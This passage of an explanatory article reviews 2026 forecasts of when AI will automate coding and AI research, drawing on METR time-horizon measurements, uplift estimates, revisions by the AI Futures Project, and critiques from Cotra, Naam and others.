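| November 2026 | All the project's forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The April 2026 change followed faster growth in time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one.

By August the forecasters had lost some faith in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If *u* is the uplift now, *U* the uplift at the milestone, and the part above 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

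*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. But nobody knows *u* very well. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An uplift of 1.2, nearer to what METR measured in its trial with developers, would push it back to May 2029.

The forecasts moved again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of that happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

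That is a big revision to base largely on one heavily redacted report about one company. The simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, while the full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The model was so far off in November that its forecast can't be relied on to the nearest month.

### Replacing the people or beating the team?

The automated coder and superhuman AI researcher milestones both compare AI alone with people alone. Suppose a company's engineers produce 1 unit of software without AI, its agents produce 3 without the engineers, and the two together produce 5. The company would rather lose the engineers than the agents, so it has reached the automated coder milestone. But laying off the engineers would cut its output by 40%.

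AI alone could therefore pass these milestones years before it overtakes a human-AI team. The superhuman coder milestone is a better guide, because an engineer's own coding would hardly matter with 900 times as much coding capacity available. But people would still choose the work, and their reviews might still improve the result.

For easier software, AI alone could be ahead sooner than the forecast dates. A shop doesn't need an agent that matches the best engineer at Anthropic to write a script for one month's sales figures.

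### Time horizons longer than a working day

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours half the time. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long. If that task length then doubled every four months, it would reach about 68 hours by December, but this is an extrapolation. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May.

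Harder tasks don't remove the problem, because someone still has to work out how long they take a person. For some of the long tasks, METR relies on experts' guesses instead of timed attempts. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in task lengths could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

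Such errors have a fairly small effect on the forecasts. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error in human times could make horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves a date by less than five months.

In November, METR published an update with longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

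### Forecasts that have already met reality

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave it a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By early March she considered her forecast much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The longest horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 within weeks of her prediction.

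Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she found the results for individual tasks hard to dismiss. METR's set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. She still gave only a 10% chance that by then AI would do all AI research, including choosing the ideas.

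AI progress has been a little slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. By August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasters were grading their own predictions, but they also published their misses, such as a predicted Chinese state takeover of the country's AI projects that hadn't happened by mid-2026.

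At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, a year after the six-month deadline had passed, though it may have reached that level sooner. Anthropic uses agents far more than most firms do, so his prediction was almost certainly too early for software as a whole.

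Even if correct, Amodei's prediction would have shown little about whether programmers were still needed. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900, AI writes 90% of the code, but the engineer does as much work as before. Amodei said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions. A forecast of how many changes reach users without a person directing or approving them would have been more useful.

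### Research automation and later dates

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target is slightly later than the AI Futures Project's latest dates. It may also be meant to attract investors and staff, so it isn't an independent forecast.

A simplified model by a researcher at METR gives a later date, predicting that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032 (METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, 2026). The model treats coding and research judgement as one skill, and its prediction dates from February, before the evidence from Anthropic. Even 99% wouldn't quite be AI alone, and the last 1% could include the decisions on which the rest of the work depends.

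In August, Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That left a one-in-five chance that companies would still depend on their engineers more than eight years later. He worried about unknown obstacles, and about agents' judgement and trustworthiness improving more slowly than their technical skill. Lifland added that developers might run short of good training data.

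The writer Ramez Naam objects to using benchmark trends at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's results with what OpenAI and Google report about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Why the dates differ

Forecasters who agree about today's agents can still give dates decades apart if they disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last. According to METR's simplified-model note, changing this one parameter can move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

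Cotra suggests that the doublings may get easier because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, but a month's work on an online shop may consist of a checkout page, a stock list and other parts that people can build separately. If longer projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working almost indefinitely, with some agents managing the others. She doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

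Some of the past progress was also easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, which gives some support for a constant pace but not for an accelerating one.

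Forecasters who expect later dates also doubt that success on benchmarks carries over to messy projects. METR's own work supports this doubt, since it finds that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Naam's 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmark. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. But Naam compares different kinds of task, and staff may be giving agents harder work as the agents improve, so the true gap could be smaller.

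Forecasts also depend on how fast computing capacity grows. *Timelines Forecast* assumed that this growth would halve from 2029 if nobody had built a superhuman coder by then. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 figures, expected a slowdown sooner. It found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, partly because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Developers can't keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of their computing.

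A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to have held Anthropic back so far. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck there that would stop progress from accelerating further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this finding rules out the strongest claims that research can't speed up without more computing power. He still considers a later bottleneck plausible, because some improvements may appear only when developers can train larger models.

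The AI Futures Project's latest dates all assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can, but Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause. If they got one, AI alone would overtake human-AI teams later than they predict, even if they were right about what agents could have done without it.
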